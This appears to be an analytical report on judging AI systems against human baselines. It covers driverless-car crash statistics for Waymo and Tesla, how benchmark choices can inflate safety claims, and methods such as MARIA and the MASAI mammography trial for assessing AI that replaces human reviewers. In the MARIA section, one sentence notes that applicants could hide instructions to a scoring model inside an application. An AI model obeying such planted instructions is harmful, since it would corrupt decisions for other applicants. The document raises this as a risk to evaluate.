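The quickest way to reduce the miles needed is to count something more common than deaths. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016) suggests counting crashes, on the grounds that seat belts and airbags would still keep most of them from becoming fatal. About a million miles would then be enough if the fleet had no crashes. This assumes that a driverless car's crashes are about as deadly as a human driver's.

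In the 2013 figures, there was one death for every 174 reported crashes. If a driverless fleet had 80% fewer crashes but each was five times as likely to kill, its death rate would match that of human drivers. A fivefold difference seems unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's vehicle testing centre, suspects that passengers in robotaxis are less likely to wear seat belts. However, Waymo's own figures suggest that its injury crashes are less severe than those of human drivers, with 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark and 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death.

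Counting crashes that cause serious injury or death is a useful compromise between counting all crashes and counting only deaths. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 21 such crashes per 100 million miles, so a fleet with none could rule out that rate in about 14 million miles. Severe crashes should also be a better guide to deaths than minor ones. But serious injuries greatly outnumber deaths, so a good combined result could hide a poor result for deaths.

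Developers can also replay past crashes in simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results apply to real roads only if the simulator reproduces what the car's sensors would detect and how other people would react.

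A simulation built only from human crashes could show how many existing dangers a driverless car removes, but it also leaves out the crashes that only a machine would have. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed beneath a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi then pulled over to the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet. Liu told Zipper that about 95% of the situations in which automated cars crash or disengage are routine for people.

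Researchers can count near misses, which happen more often than crashes. These include episodes of hard braking and moments when two vehicles were a second or two from colliding. To estimate deaths from these counts, researchers must assume a fixed ratio between near misses and fatal crashes, but a ratio that holds for human drivers may not hold for software. For example, a computer that reacts faster than a person might often brake hard without danger.

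Some dangers would also produce few near misses of this kind. In October 2025, a Waymo that was not equipped for freeways drove onto one by mistake near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right-hand lane. No vehicle touched it. Four drove around it without trouble, but the fifth hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

Bayesian statistics can combine all this evidence with the death count. The analyst starts with a "prior", a range of death rates weighted by how plausible each seemed beforehand, and updates it as the miles accumulate. The method therefore adds an assumption, which is the choice of prior. Suppose an optimist's prior is equivalent to having already seen one death in 200 million miles, and a sceptic's to having seen one in 50 million. Both then learn of two deaths in 271.3 million miles.

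| | Optimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the fleet beats the human death rate, before the miles | 89% | 42% |
| The same probability, after the miles | 89% | 68% |

The sceptic has learned something, but the optimist's confidence still comes almost entirely from the prior. A good prior could be based on injury crashes and simulations, but it would then depend on their assumptions.

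### New software and new cities

The no-death formula works only if the death rate stays the same for the whole trial, but companies keep changing the software. Koopman argues that they should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because one bad release could make a safe car dangerous. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, suggested that a flawed update might have been the cause. Waymo would not discuss that possibility directly, but said it tests every major update on real roads and in simulation.

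A long record can hide a recent drop in safety. Suppose a fleet drives 240 million miles at 0.2 deaths per 100 million, and an update then raises the rate to 2. After another 30 million miles, the expected rate over the whole record is 0.4, well below the human rate of 1.09, even though the current software is almost twice as dangerous as human drivers.

Yet if the count of miles restarted with every update, no version might ever drive enough to be shown safer than a human. At 4 million miles a week, a single version would have to drive for almost 16 months without a death or an update. Waymo argues for pooling miles from different releases because smaller groups have less statistical power, recent miles make up most of the total, and researchers have long pooled different manufacturers' versions of a technology such as automatic braking. It relies on separate checks before each release to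 show that the new version is safe.

A middle course is to give old miles less weight the more the software has changed since they were driven. Outsiders would struggle to do this with Waymo, whose public downloads divide its miles by location but not by software version. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) even had to estimate the miles in its study period from Waymo's published milestones. Its rate of reported incidents ranged from 4.8 to 6.3 per million miles, depending on the total it assumed.

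Shared software also undermines the assumption that crashes are independent. Human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time, but a software flaw can affect a whole fleet at once. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymos stopped and blocked major junctions. In Wuhan in April 2026, Apollo Go's cars stopped across the city, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. A fleet could drive hundreds of millions of miles with a clean record and then have several fatal crashes on the day conditions exposed such a flaw.

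Moving to a new city changes the roads, the weather and the behaviour of other drivers. Waymo's first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta were enough to show fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, but not enough to show a difference in serious injuries. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 1.2 crashes with a serious injury or death. It had none, but a driver with the human rate would also have none 30% of the time. The national rate predicts only 0.06 deaths over that distance, so the Atlanta record provides almost no evidence about deaths, and any confidence has to come from miles driven elsewhere. How much those miles count depends on how similar the places are. None of the five areas in Waymo's 271.3 million total miles gets much snow, so the total provides almost no evidence about driving in snow.

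## Do driverless cars crash less than people, and how can the comparison be manipulated?

Waymo's driverless cars crash less often per mile than the average human driver in the cities where they operate. Waymo's researchers and an independent institute both found this, using different methods. The size of the advantage depends on which drivers, streets and crashes an analyst compares, and some choices change it severalfold. Waymo's record is still too short to show whether its cars have fewer fatal crashes, but crashes with injuries are common enough to compare. Outsiders can't calculate a reliable crash rate for most other companies.

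### Waymo's own studies

*Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers the 7.1 million driverless miles that Waymo had completed by October 2023. The cars had 55% fewer police-reported crashes per mile than human drivers. When the researchers counted every crash with any damage, the results were mixed, partly because nobody knows how many scrapes human drivers don't report.

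A larger, peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with the American regulator NHTSA about automated vehicle crashes, under a rule called the Standing General Order. They built the human benchmark from police records and state estimates of miles travelled, and limited it to the same vehicle types, road types and places. Otherwise, they would have compared city taxis with human driving that included trucks and freeways.

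The researchers also sorted the crashes into eleven types, because a lower total can hide an increase in one type. None of the eleven showed a statistically significant increase. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, where the injury rate was 96% lower (95% confidence interval, 87% to 99%). Injury rates were also significantly lower for crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and for single-vehicle crashes. For the rarer types, the absence of a significant increase is weak evidence, because a study of this size could easily miss a real increase.

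Waymo's safety page extends the comparison to 271.3 million miles through June 2026. Waymo had 15 intersection crashes with injuries, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. It had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians instead of the expected 93, and 9 with cyclists instead of 65. The reduction was proportionally much smaller for rear-end crashes with injuries, with 88 instead of 169. These make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. The page leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively few miles.

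### The Insurance Institute's study

In July 2026, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published an independent comparison, *Rise of the machines*. They started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded about a quarter of these because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had taken place. In some of the excluded cases, the arm of a parking gate had come down on the car.

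The researchers' hardest problem was that companies reported even the lightest contact, while human drivers fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police. They read the description of each of the remaining 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They accepted an answer if at least two of the three researchers agreed, and settled the other cases by discussion. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

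Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. People driving in the same urban areas had about 900,000 police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million, again excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The overall result depends heavily on the filter. Waymo's driverless cars appeared in 372 of the 736 crashes. If we counted all 372, Waymo's rate would be 7.4 per million miles, 83% higher than the human rate. If we counted only the 25 that the researchers were sure about, it would be 88% lower than the human rate. The first figure is plainly unfair to Waymo because it compares every Waymo scrape with only the human crashes that were reported to police. The second leaves out borderline crashes that some people would have reported.

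Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against the reports' notes about the police. The police were involved in 68% of the crashes marked "yes", 42% of the "maybes" and 16% of those marked "no". Teoh and colleagues concluded that their count was, if anything, too high. But the "no" group is so large that 16% of it is a lot of crashes. If the same percentages apply to Waymo's driverless cars, the police were involved in about 83 of their crashes rather than 64, and the cars' crash rate would be 59% lower than the human one instead of 68% lower. Even the 59% figure may understate Waymo's advantage, because the police are probably more likely to get involved when one of the cars is driverless.

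In the study's two-vehicle crashes, a Waymo rear-ended another vehicle twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other vehicles rear-ended a Waymo 13 times, a rate 40% below that for human drivers, although that difference could be due to chance.

Part of the reduction in injuries comes from cars being empty rather than from driving skill. In 31 of the 64 crashes, the Waymo had nobody inside to hurt. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment have fallen by 82%, about as much as injury crashes. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference.

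### Why the cities differ

Teoh and colleagues found the smallest reduction in San Francisco, apart from Austin, where Waymo had driven too little to judge. Waymo's own figures put San Francisco first among these three cities:

| | All crashes (Teoh and colleagues) | Injury crashes (Teoh and colleagues) | Injury crashes (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 81% lower | 71% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 77% lower | 65% lower |
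| San Francisco | 35% lower | 76% lower | 90% lower |

Waymo's crash rate varied less across the three cities than the human rate did. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars had 1.10 crashes per million miles in Phoenix, 1.16 in Los Angeles and 1.56 in San Francisco. The human rate ranged from 2.40 in the San Francisco area to 4.63 in Phoenix.

Some of that variation probably comes from what the police record. Drivers in Arizona had to report crashes with at least $300 of damage, while the threshold in California and Texas was $1,000. A lower threshold adds minor crashes to the human total, which makes Waymo look better in Phoenix. In the San Francisco area, 53% of police-reported crashes involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that police records there leave out many minor crashes. When Teoh and colleagues counted only injury crashes, the gap between the cities almost disappeared.

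The choice of area also affects the comparison. Waymo's cars drove roughly within San Francisco itself, but the human figures in the IIHS study cover the whole urban area, including Oakland. Crash rates are usually higher in dense districts, so Waymo gives each part of a city the same weight in the human benchmark as it has in Waymo's own driving. Waymo also divides the human injury rate by 0.68, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

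The IIHS study's human injury rate for Phoenix was 1.33 per million miles. Dividing it by 0.68 gives 1.96, almost exactly Waymo's benchmark of 1.95. The study's rate for San Francisco was 1.27, and the same division gives 1.87, but Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Most of the remaining gap is presumably because Waymo's benchmark covers drivers on San Francisco's streets rather than across the Bay Area.

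The results for the other two cities rest on very few crashes, six in Los Angeles and two in Austin. Human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes over the same distance in Austin, about 555,000 miles, so Waymo's rate there was 3% higher. Two crashes are too few to judge whether Waymo is better or worse than people in Austin.

### One record against three benchmarks

Waymo's cars drove 82.4 million miles in the San Francisco Bay Area through June 2026 and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. We can compare this one record with three human benchmarks:

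| Human benchmark | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The streets Waymo uses, corrected for unreported crashes | 6.71 | 90% lower |
| The same streets, without the correction | 4.56 | 85% lower |
| The whole urban area, police reports only (Teoh and colleagues) | 1.27 | 47% lower |

The third comparison is the least fair. Waymo's 0.67 includes minor injuries that someone merely alleged, while the human figure includes only injuries in police records and covers earlier years and quieter roads. Waymo still does better than human drivers in all three comparisons. But a company with a smaller true advantage could go from looking worse than human drivers to looking better by switching benchmarks.

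#### Unreported crashes

Across all five areas, correcting for unreported crashes raises Waymo's advantage in injury crashes from 74% to 82%. The correction is reasonable, because companies must report every alleged injury, while people often don't. However, the estimate that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported is national, and the true figure may differ between cities. Without any such correction, Waymo still finds reductions of 82% in airbag crashes and 95% in serious injuries.

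#### Sober and attentive drivers

The human benchmark includes impaired and distracted drivers, so it is easier to beat than the careful and competent driver that British and UN rules use as their standard. No crash rate exists for that kind of driver.

An invented example shows how much the choice between these two drivers could matter. Suppose impaired and distracted drivers cover 10% of the miles and have 40% of the injury crashes. Everyone else then has a crash rate one third below the average, and Waymo's advantage shrinks from 82% to 73% when it is compared with them. Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger, but it uses that model to test how well the software avoids collisions, not to calculate a crash rate on real roads.

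#### New cars and professional drivers

Newer cars crash less, partly because many brake automatically. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The age of the cars therefore explains only a little of Waymo's advantage, though it would matter far more for a company with a small advantage.

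Since Waymo runs a taxi service, it might also be fairer to compare it with taxi drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) made a similar comparison for San Francisco, using crash and mileage data for human drivers working for Uber and other ride-hailing services. Waymo says no public data on such drivers cover a wide range of crash types across the cities where it operates.

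#### Fault

Waymo's headline figures count all crashes, whoever caused them. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. A company could count only those 10, compare them with all human crashes and report a 95% reduction. As with deaths, a fair comparison would also leave out the human drivers who were not to blame. Police-reported crashes involve about 1.8 vehicles on average. If exactly one driver is to blame in each crash, the human rate of at-fault crashes is 2.26 per million miles, and Waymo's is 91% lower.

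Counting only at-fault crashes also gives the company a reason to blame someone else. A car that brakes for no reason can cause a rear-end crash for which the driver behind is legally responsible. Driver-assistance systems complicate fault further because a person is supposed to be supervising them. General Motors says its Super Cruise system has had no at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles, but Koopman points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that this is not the same as having no crashes.

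#### Crashes, vehicles and total travel

Some mistakes make driverless cars look worse. The mismatch in Raifman's comparison of deaths can also arise with crashes. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The right figure to compare with a driverless fleet's is 3.3. An analyst who used 1.9 would conclude that a fleet as safe as people was almost 80% more dangerous. The mistake is easy to make because government summaries usually list crashes rather than vehicles.

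Whether Waymo's cars increase the total number of crashes depends on how many human-driven miles they replace. Waymo wrongly says on its page that, because its cars have over 80% fewer crashes, they could increase the total only by raising overall travel by more than 80%. At Waymo's rates, its cars add injury crashes if they drive more than about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replace. Suppose they drove 100 million miles and replaced only 10 million, because most passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a train. They would have 67 injury crashes and prevent about 38, even though overall travel in a large city would barely have increased.

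That is an extreme case, and most Waymo trips probably replace a taxi or a private car. But Waymos also drive empty between passengers, and Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* cites a report that they spend nearly 15% more time doing so than Uber and Lyft vehicles. The article also notes that crash counts leave out dangers such as driverless cars blocking emergency vehicles.

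### Tesla's comparisons

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, brakes and changes lanes, but a human driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla's published figures compare drivers using the software with drivers not using it, so they don't show how safe the software would be alone.

In July 2025 Tesla's chief financial officer said a car using FSD was ten times safer. In November the company revised its method and began claiming that FSD was seven times safer than the average driver. Reuters (2026) asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review the method, and ten of them called the result misleading marketing.

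The largest error was comparing different types of crash. Tesla counted crashes in which its cars' airbags deployed, then compared them with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed away. Many towed vehicles have been in crashes too mild to set off an airbag, so the human total was too high. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, repeated the calculation using airbag crashes on both sides, the tenfold advantage fell to about threefold.

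Tesla says on its website that the tow-away database is the closest match to its own records, because NHTSA's broader sample of police reports consists mostly of minor crashes and its database of deaths covers only the most severe. This is a fair reason to prefer the tow-away data to the other two. But according to Reuters, the tow-away data also show which crashes involved airbags, so Tesla could have selected only those. Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions.

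Tesla also says the more direct comparison is with Teslas that people drive themselves, and this is a much better baseline. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports that by early 2026, cars using FSD in the United States and Canada had had 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one every 5.3 million miles. TeslaMagz, a fan site, gives Tesla's figures for two of the baselines below.

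| Baseline | Miles per major collision | Distance with FSD, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| US average, as Tesla calculates it | 699,000 | 7.6 |
| US average, roughly corrected to airbag crashes only | about 2.1 million | about 2.5 |
| Teslas driven manually, with automatic braking and similar features | 2.3 million | 2.3 |

Koopman calculated that, on highways alone, the advantage over manually driven Teslas with these features was only 1.8 times. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of evidence for approval in Europe, compares the same groups on four types of road and reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD, or 1.7 to 3.2 times as much distance between them.

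Tesla improved the comparison by separating highway miles from other miles. In North America in 2025, 63% of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles in Teslas with active safety features. In Tesla's estimate of the US average, major collisions are about three times as common per mile off the highway as on it. If Tesla combined all the miles, the difference in roads alone would make FSD look about 17% safer.

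But drivers also choose when to use FSD on each type of road. They may switch it off in heavy rain, near roadworks or at a confusing junction. Suppose there is one crash per million easy miles and five per million hard miles, whether or not the software is on. If 90% of FSD miles are easy but only 60% of manual miles are, FSD will have 46% fewer crashes per mile without being any safer, a difference within the range Tesla reports. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and describes its results as associations rather than proof of cause and effect.

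Tesla's data also suggest that something besides technology affects the results. The company treats its pre-2014 cars, which lack active safety features, as a stand-in for the average American car. Koopman noticed that off the highway these old Teslas went 776,000 miles between major collisions, compared with 505,000 for the US average. They had no FSD or automatic braking, so their advantage must come from their drivers, the places where they drive, the way Tesla counts crashes or some other feature of the cars. The same factors could make FSD look safer than it is whenever Tesla compares it with the US average.

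The US average for each type of road is partly based on Tesla's own cars. The federal databases do not divide crashes and miles the way Tesla does, so Tesla took the ratio between highway and other crashes from its own manually driven fleet. It used a similar method to estimate minor collisions for the whole country. These estimates assume that American drivers follow the same pattern as Tesla owners.

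Two more of Tesla's choices may reduce FSD's crash count. Tesla includes a crash only if FSD was on in the five seconds before it, while NHTSA requires a report if such a system was on in the 30 seconds before. If the software makes a mistake and the driver takes control eight seconds before a crash, Tesla doesn't count the crash against FSD. Tesla also relies on its cars to report crashes automatically, but a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends the report. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data.

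Tesla has used these comparisons to claim that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year in the United States. The claim assumes that FSD-equipped Teslas replace every vehicle, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and that each is at least seven times safer than the one it replaces. According to Gadget Review's *Tesla Allegedly Showed Misleading Data to Get Full Self-Driving Approved*, a Tesla manager presented the sevenfold figure and a similar estimate of lives saved to Swedish regulators.

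Tesla's robotaxis are a separate case, because some of them run with no human supervisor in the car. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reported a claim the company made in July 2026. If a "notable" incident means a crash with an airbag deployment, this record is weak evidence that the robotaxis are safer than human drivers. At Waymo's benchmark rate for Austin, where Tesla started its service, human drivers would have about 0.9 such crashes over that distance and a 41% chance of having none.

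Critics can also overstate their case. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) reported that airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems rose by 186% off the highway and 160% on it in the first nine months of 2026, compared with a year earlier, and that crashes had grown faster than miles. That is a worrying change from Tesla's earlier record, but it doesn't by itself show that FSD is now worse than human drivers. The share of miles driven off the highway also rose from 36% to 42%, which would raise the overall crash rate by about 7% even if the software stayed the same.

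### What outsiders need to repeat the calculation

To check a company's claim, an outsider needs its mileage by place, date and type of road, and a list of its crashes showing how severe each one was and whether the automation was on. They also need to know exactly how the company built its human benchmark. Waymo publishes most of this. Its downloads include the miles driven in each area, ID numbers that link its crashes to NHTSA's records, and the local data it uses to adjust for different streets.

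Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), so Teoh and colleagues could not calculate crash rates for Cruise or Amazon's Zoox, although they had both companies' crash reports. Some mileage is available through regulators. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* used figures that Waymo and Cruise gave California authorities, and found a higher crash rate for Cruise.

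The IIHS study still relied on Waymo's own count of its miles, but a moderate error would not change the conclusion. If Waymo had overstated its mileage by 10%, its crash rate would be 65% lower than the human rate instead of 68%. Its crash rate would reach the human rate only if it had driven less than a third of the miles it reported.

Tesla publishes FSD mileage by type of road, but it withholds the details of individual crashes. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote that Tesla is the only company that routinely redacts these details from its crash reports as confidential business information. So outsiders can recalculate Tesla's crash rate per mile, but they cannot check which crashes it left out.

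In April 2026, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage for each location and to keep a single, current record of each crash. It also asked the agency to stop companies from redacting entire descriptions and to make them describe damage more precisely than "minor damage". In June, Senators Markey and Blumenthal also asked NHTSA to make companies provide the data and methods behind any safety claim they make publicly, and report dangerous events that don't involve a crash, such as blocking an ambulance. The senators wrote that NHTSA regards its reporting rule as an early warning of defects rather than a way to compare companies.

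Researchers can compare the kinds of crashes that companies have even without mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that reports driverless crashes to NHTSA, but its method cannot show whether any kind of crash has become more or less common per mile. For example, rear-end crashes make up almost three times as large a share of injury crashes for Waymo as for human drivers, but Waymo has about half as many of them per mile.

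## How can an AI be compared with a human process whose error rate is unknown?

Analysts can compare driverless cars with human drivers because police forces and insurers record crashes. Most of the office and professional work that AI systems take over leaves no such record. A grant panel keeps its scores, but nobody counts how often it chose the wrong applicant. Chen and colleagues at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, give four reasons why the right answers may be missing.

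- **Unknowable:** a language model may do well on a test for offensive text, but nobody can trace how much social harm it causes once people use it.
- **Delayed:** the effects of a government policy may become clear only after many years.
- **Expensive:** three specialists who each spent five hours on a scientific paper would judge it very reliably, but no journal could afford that for every submission.
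- **Withheld:** an organisation could check how accurate and fair its reviewers are, but it may prefer not to.

Unless the answers are unknowable, an organisation can wait for them if they are delayed, start recording them if they are withheld, and pay for them on a sample of cases if they are expensive. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) took the last approach to scientific peer review in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours, almost six per paper, assessing human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They rated 2,960 separate criticisms for correctness, importance and evidence. On a score combining all three, a reviewer built on GPT-5.2 reached 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer.

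Expert answers can also be wrong. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people classified knee X-rays with and without AI. AI assistance strongly improved their accuracy as measured against the dataset's original labels, but the improvement shrank and was no longer statistically significant when measured against an independent radiologist standard.

### Comparing two processes without an answer key

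Chen and colleagues designed MARIA for organisations that have no right answers to check against. It compares the old and new processes in up to three ways.

Predictability is how little the output changes when nothing important in the input has changed. An evaluator can run the same application through the system several times, or reword it, and see how much the scores change. They can also check whether separate systems give the same answer.

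Capability covers the underlying model's benchmark scores and how well and how quickly the whole system does its job. It is awkward for assessing risk because Chen and colleagues treat higher capability as a sign of both better work and greater potential for harm.

To test for "interaction dominance", the two systems play games against each other. In a persuasion duel, for example, each system tries to change the other's beliefs and loses points for changing its own beliefs without good reason. Chen and colleagues suggest running thousands of matches, which human reviewers could not do. It is also unclear why the winner of a persuasion duel would be a safer judge of applications.

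One process ranks above another only if it does at least as well on every chosen measure and better on at least one. Otherwise the two are "incomparable". Under this rule, evaluators don't have to decide how much unfairness a gain in speed is worth. But an AI system is usually faster than the people it replaces and has at least one weakness that they lack, so in many comparisons neither will rank above the other.

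Chen and colleagues tried the method on an organisation where two people score each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria. If their weighted totals differ by more than a threshold, such as one point, a third person reviews the application. The organisation wants a language model to replace one of the first two reviewers.

The researchers had the model score each application ten times and tested reworded versions. Both the human and AI scores were stable, but their average levels differed, and the AI was slightly more sensitive to wording. The AI agreed with human reviewers less than they agreed with each other. The mixed pair was faster, but its scores may have favoured large suppliers. An applicant could also now hide instructions to the model in an application. The number of third reviews changed, but Chen and colleagues do not say whether it rose or fell, and they give no figures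 for any of these findings.

They carried out only the first two of MARIA's four phases, which cover preparation and comparing outputs. They left calibration, the games and the final ranking for later, so the case does not show whether the mixed pair is riskier than two humans.

Calibration alone could change the result. Suppose the AI ranks applicants exactly as the reviewer it replaces would, but scores each one half a point lower. Two scores for the same applicant that would have been 0.7 points apart could then be 1.2 points apart and trigger a third review.

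### Why consistency and agreement can mislead

Human reviewers are often inconsistent. In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence, the chairs of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had two separate committees judge the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed on 43 of them, and each rejected about half the papers the other accepted (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23%, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). If they had decided at random with the same acceptance rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%.

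A language model could easily be more consistent than these committees without judging papers any better. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by counting the references in each paper. They used later citations as a rough check on whether the 2014 reviewers had judged well. The reviewers' scores for accepted papers had no significant correlation with citations seven years later, though rejected papers with lower scores did tend to have less impact.

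In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) sampled a model's answer to each question 50 times to test whether consistency is a sign that the model is correct. In one set of results on hard science questions, the models were highly consistent in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

Comparing different models is of limited help because they often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), typical pairs of models from different companies gave the same answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong, and more accurate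 models shared their mistakes more often.

Shared mistakes matter because organisations use two reviewers so that one can catch what the other misses. Kim and colleagues found that 21% of criticisms overlapped between pairs of AI reviewers, compared with 3% between pairs of humans. No human had raised about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms, so replacing one person in a pair could add a new perspective. Replacing both with AI would probably make the pair more consistent but worse at catching errors.

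Measuring agreement with people has a different flaw because it treats the old process as correct. Suppose two reviewers make the same mistake on 20 of 100 applications because both favour well-known companies. A model with the same bias would agree with them on all 100, while a model that was always right would agree on only 80. MARIA assumes that the existing process carries a tolerable level of risk and that the AI has not learned that process's faults from past decisions. But a general-purpose model could have picked up the same bias elsewhere.

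Tests based on agreement can at least be made more rigorous. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) takes several human labels for each item, typically three, replaces one at random with a model's label, and measures how much agreement falls. By default, a model passes if there is 95% confidence that disagreement rises by no more than a tenth. About 100 items are often enough. The researchers tried 18 models on 20 datasets, and 35% of the combinations they tested passed, or 47% when each model used its best prompting technique.

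The permitted loss of agreement grows as human agreement falls. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, agreement may fall by 0.01 if people start at 0.9, but by 0.07 if they start at 0.3. This makes sense for subjective tasks, where good judges will sometimes disagree. But careless judges also disagree, so it would be easier to justify replacing careless staff with a model.

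### A randomised trial against the old process

If outcomes eventually become visible, an organisation can assign cases at random to the old and new processes and count the failures in each group. The organisation doesn't need to know the old process's error rate in advance, because the trial measures both.

The new process often has another advantage, such as lower cost, so a non-inferiority test like the one described for driverless cars may be enough. Researchers set the margin before the trial, and the new process passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference stays within it.

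The Swedish trial MASAI tested AI in breast cancer screening this way. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how the trial randomly assigned women to this standard reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or higher.

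Nobody can tell on the day of screening which cancers the radiologists have missed. The trial therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next one, or within two years of the last round. Some of these tumours were not visible at screening, but randomisation should spread them roughly evenly between the groups.

The margin allowed at most 20% more interval cancers with AI than without it. Lång and colleagues chose this figure by weighing interval cancers against the radiologists' workload, which is a value judgement rather than a statistical result.

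| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |

The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is below 1.20, so the AI-supported procedure passed.

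Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases", but the trial did not establish a reduction in interval cancers. Its confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial also passed only narrowly. By a standard approximation, 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82 would have pushed the upper limit above the 1.20 threshold. If both groups had had 93, the upper limit would have been about 1.33 and the trial would have been inconclusive. With both groups at that same rate, the trial would have needed about 130,000 women in each group to pass.

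The other results strengthen the case for AI. Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers at screening, a difference too large to put down to chance. They did 44% fewer readings, with no increase in the rate of false alarms.

Sánchez notes that the trial did not test whether AI-supported reading reduces deaths from breast cancer or leads to overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found 60 cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue in the AI group and 38 in the other group. Finding these early may save lives, but some might never have become dangerous.

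The trial also tested one version of the software, with 16 radiologists at one centre. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* applied that version and a newer one to past examinations. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1%. Under MASAI's procedure, a second radiologist reads only the examinations with the highest score, so an update can change which women's examinations are read twice.

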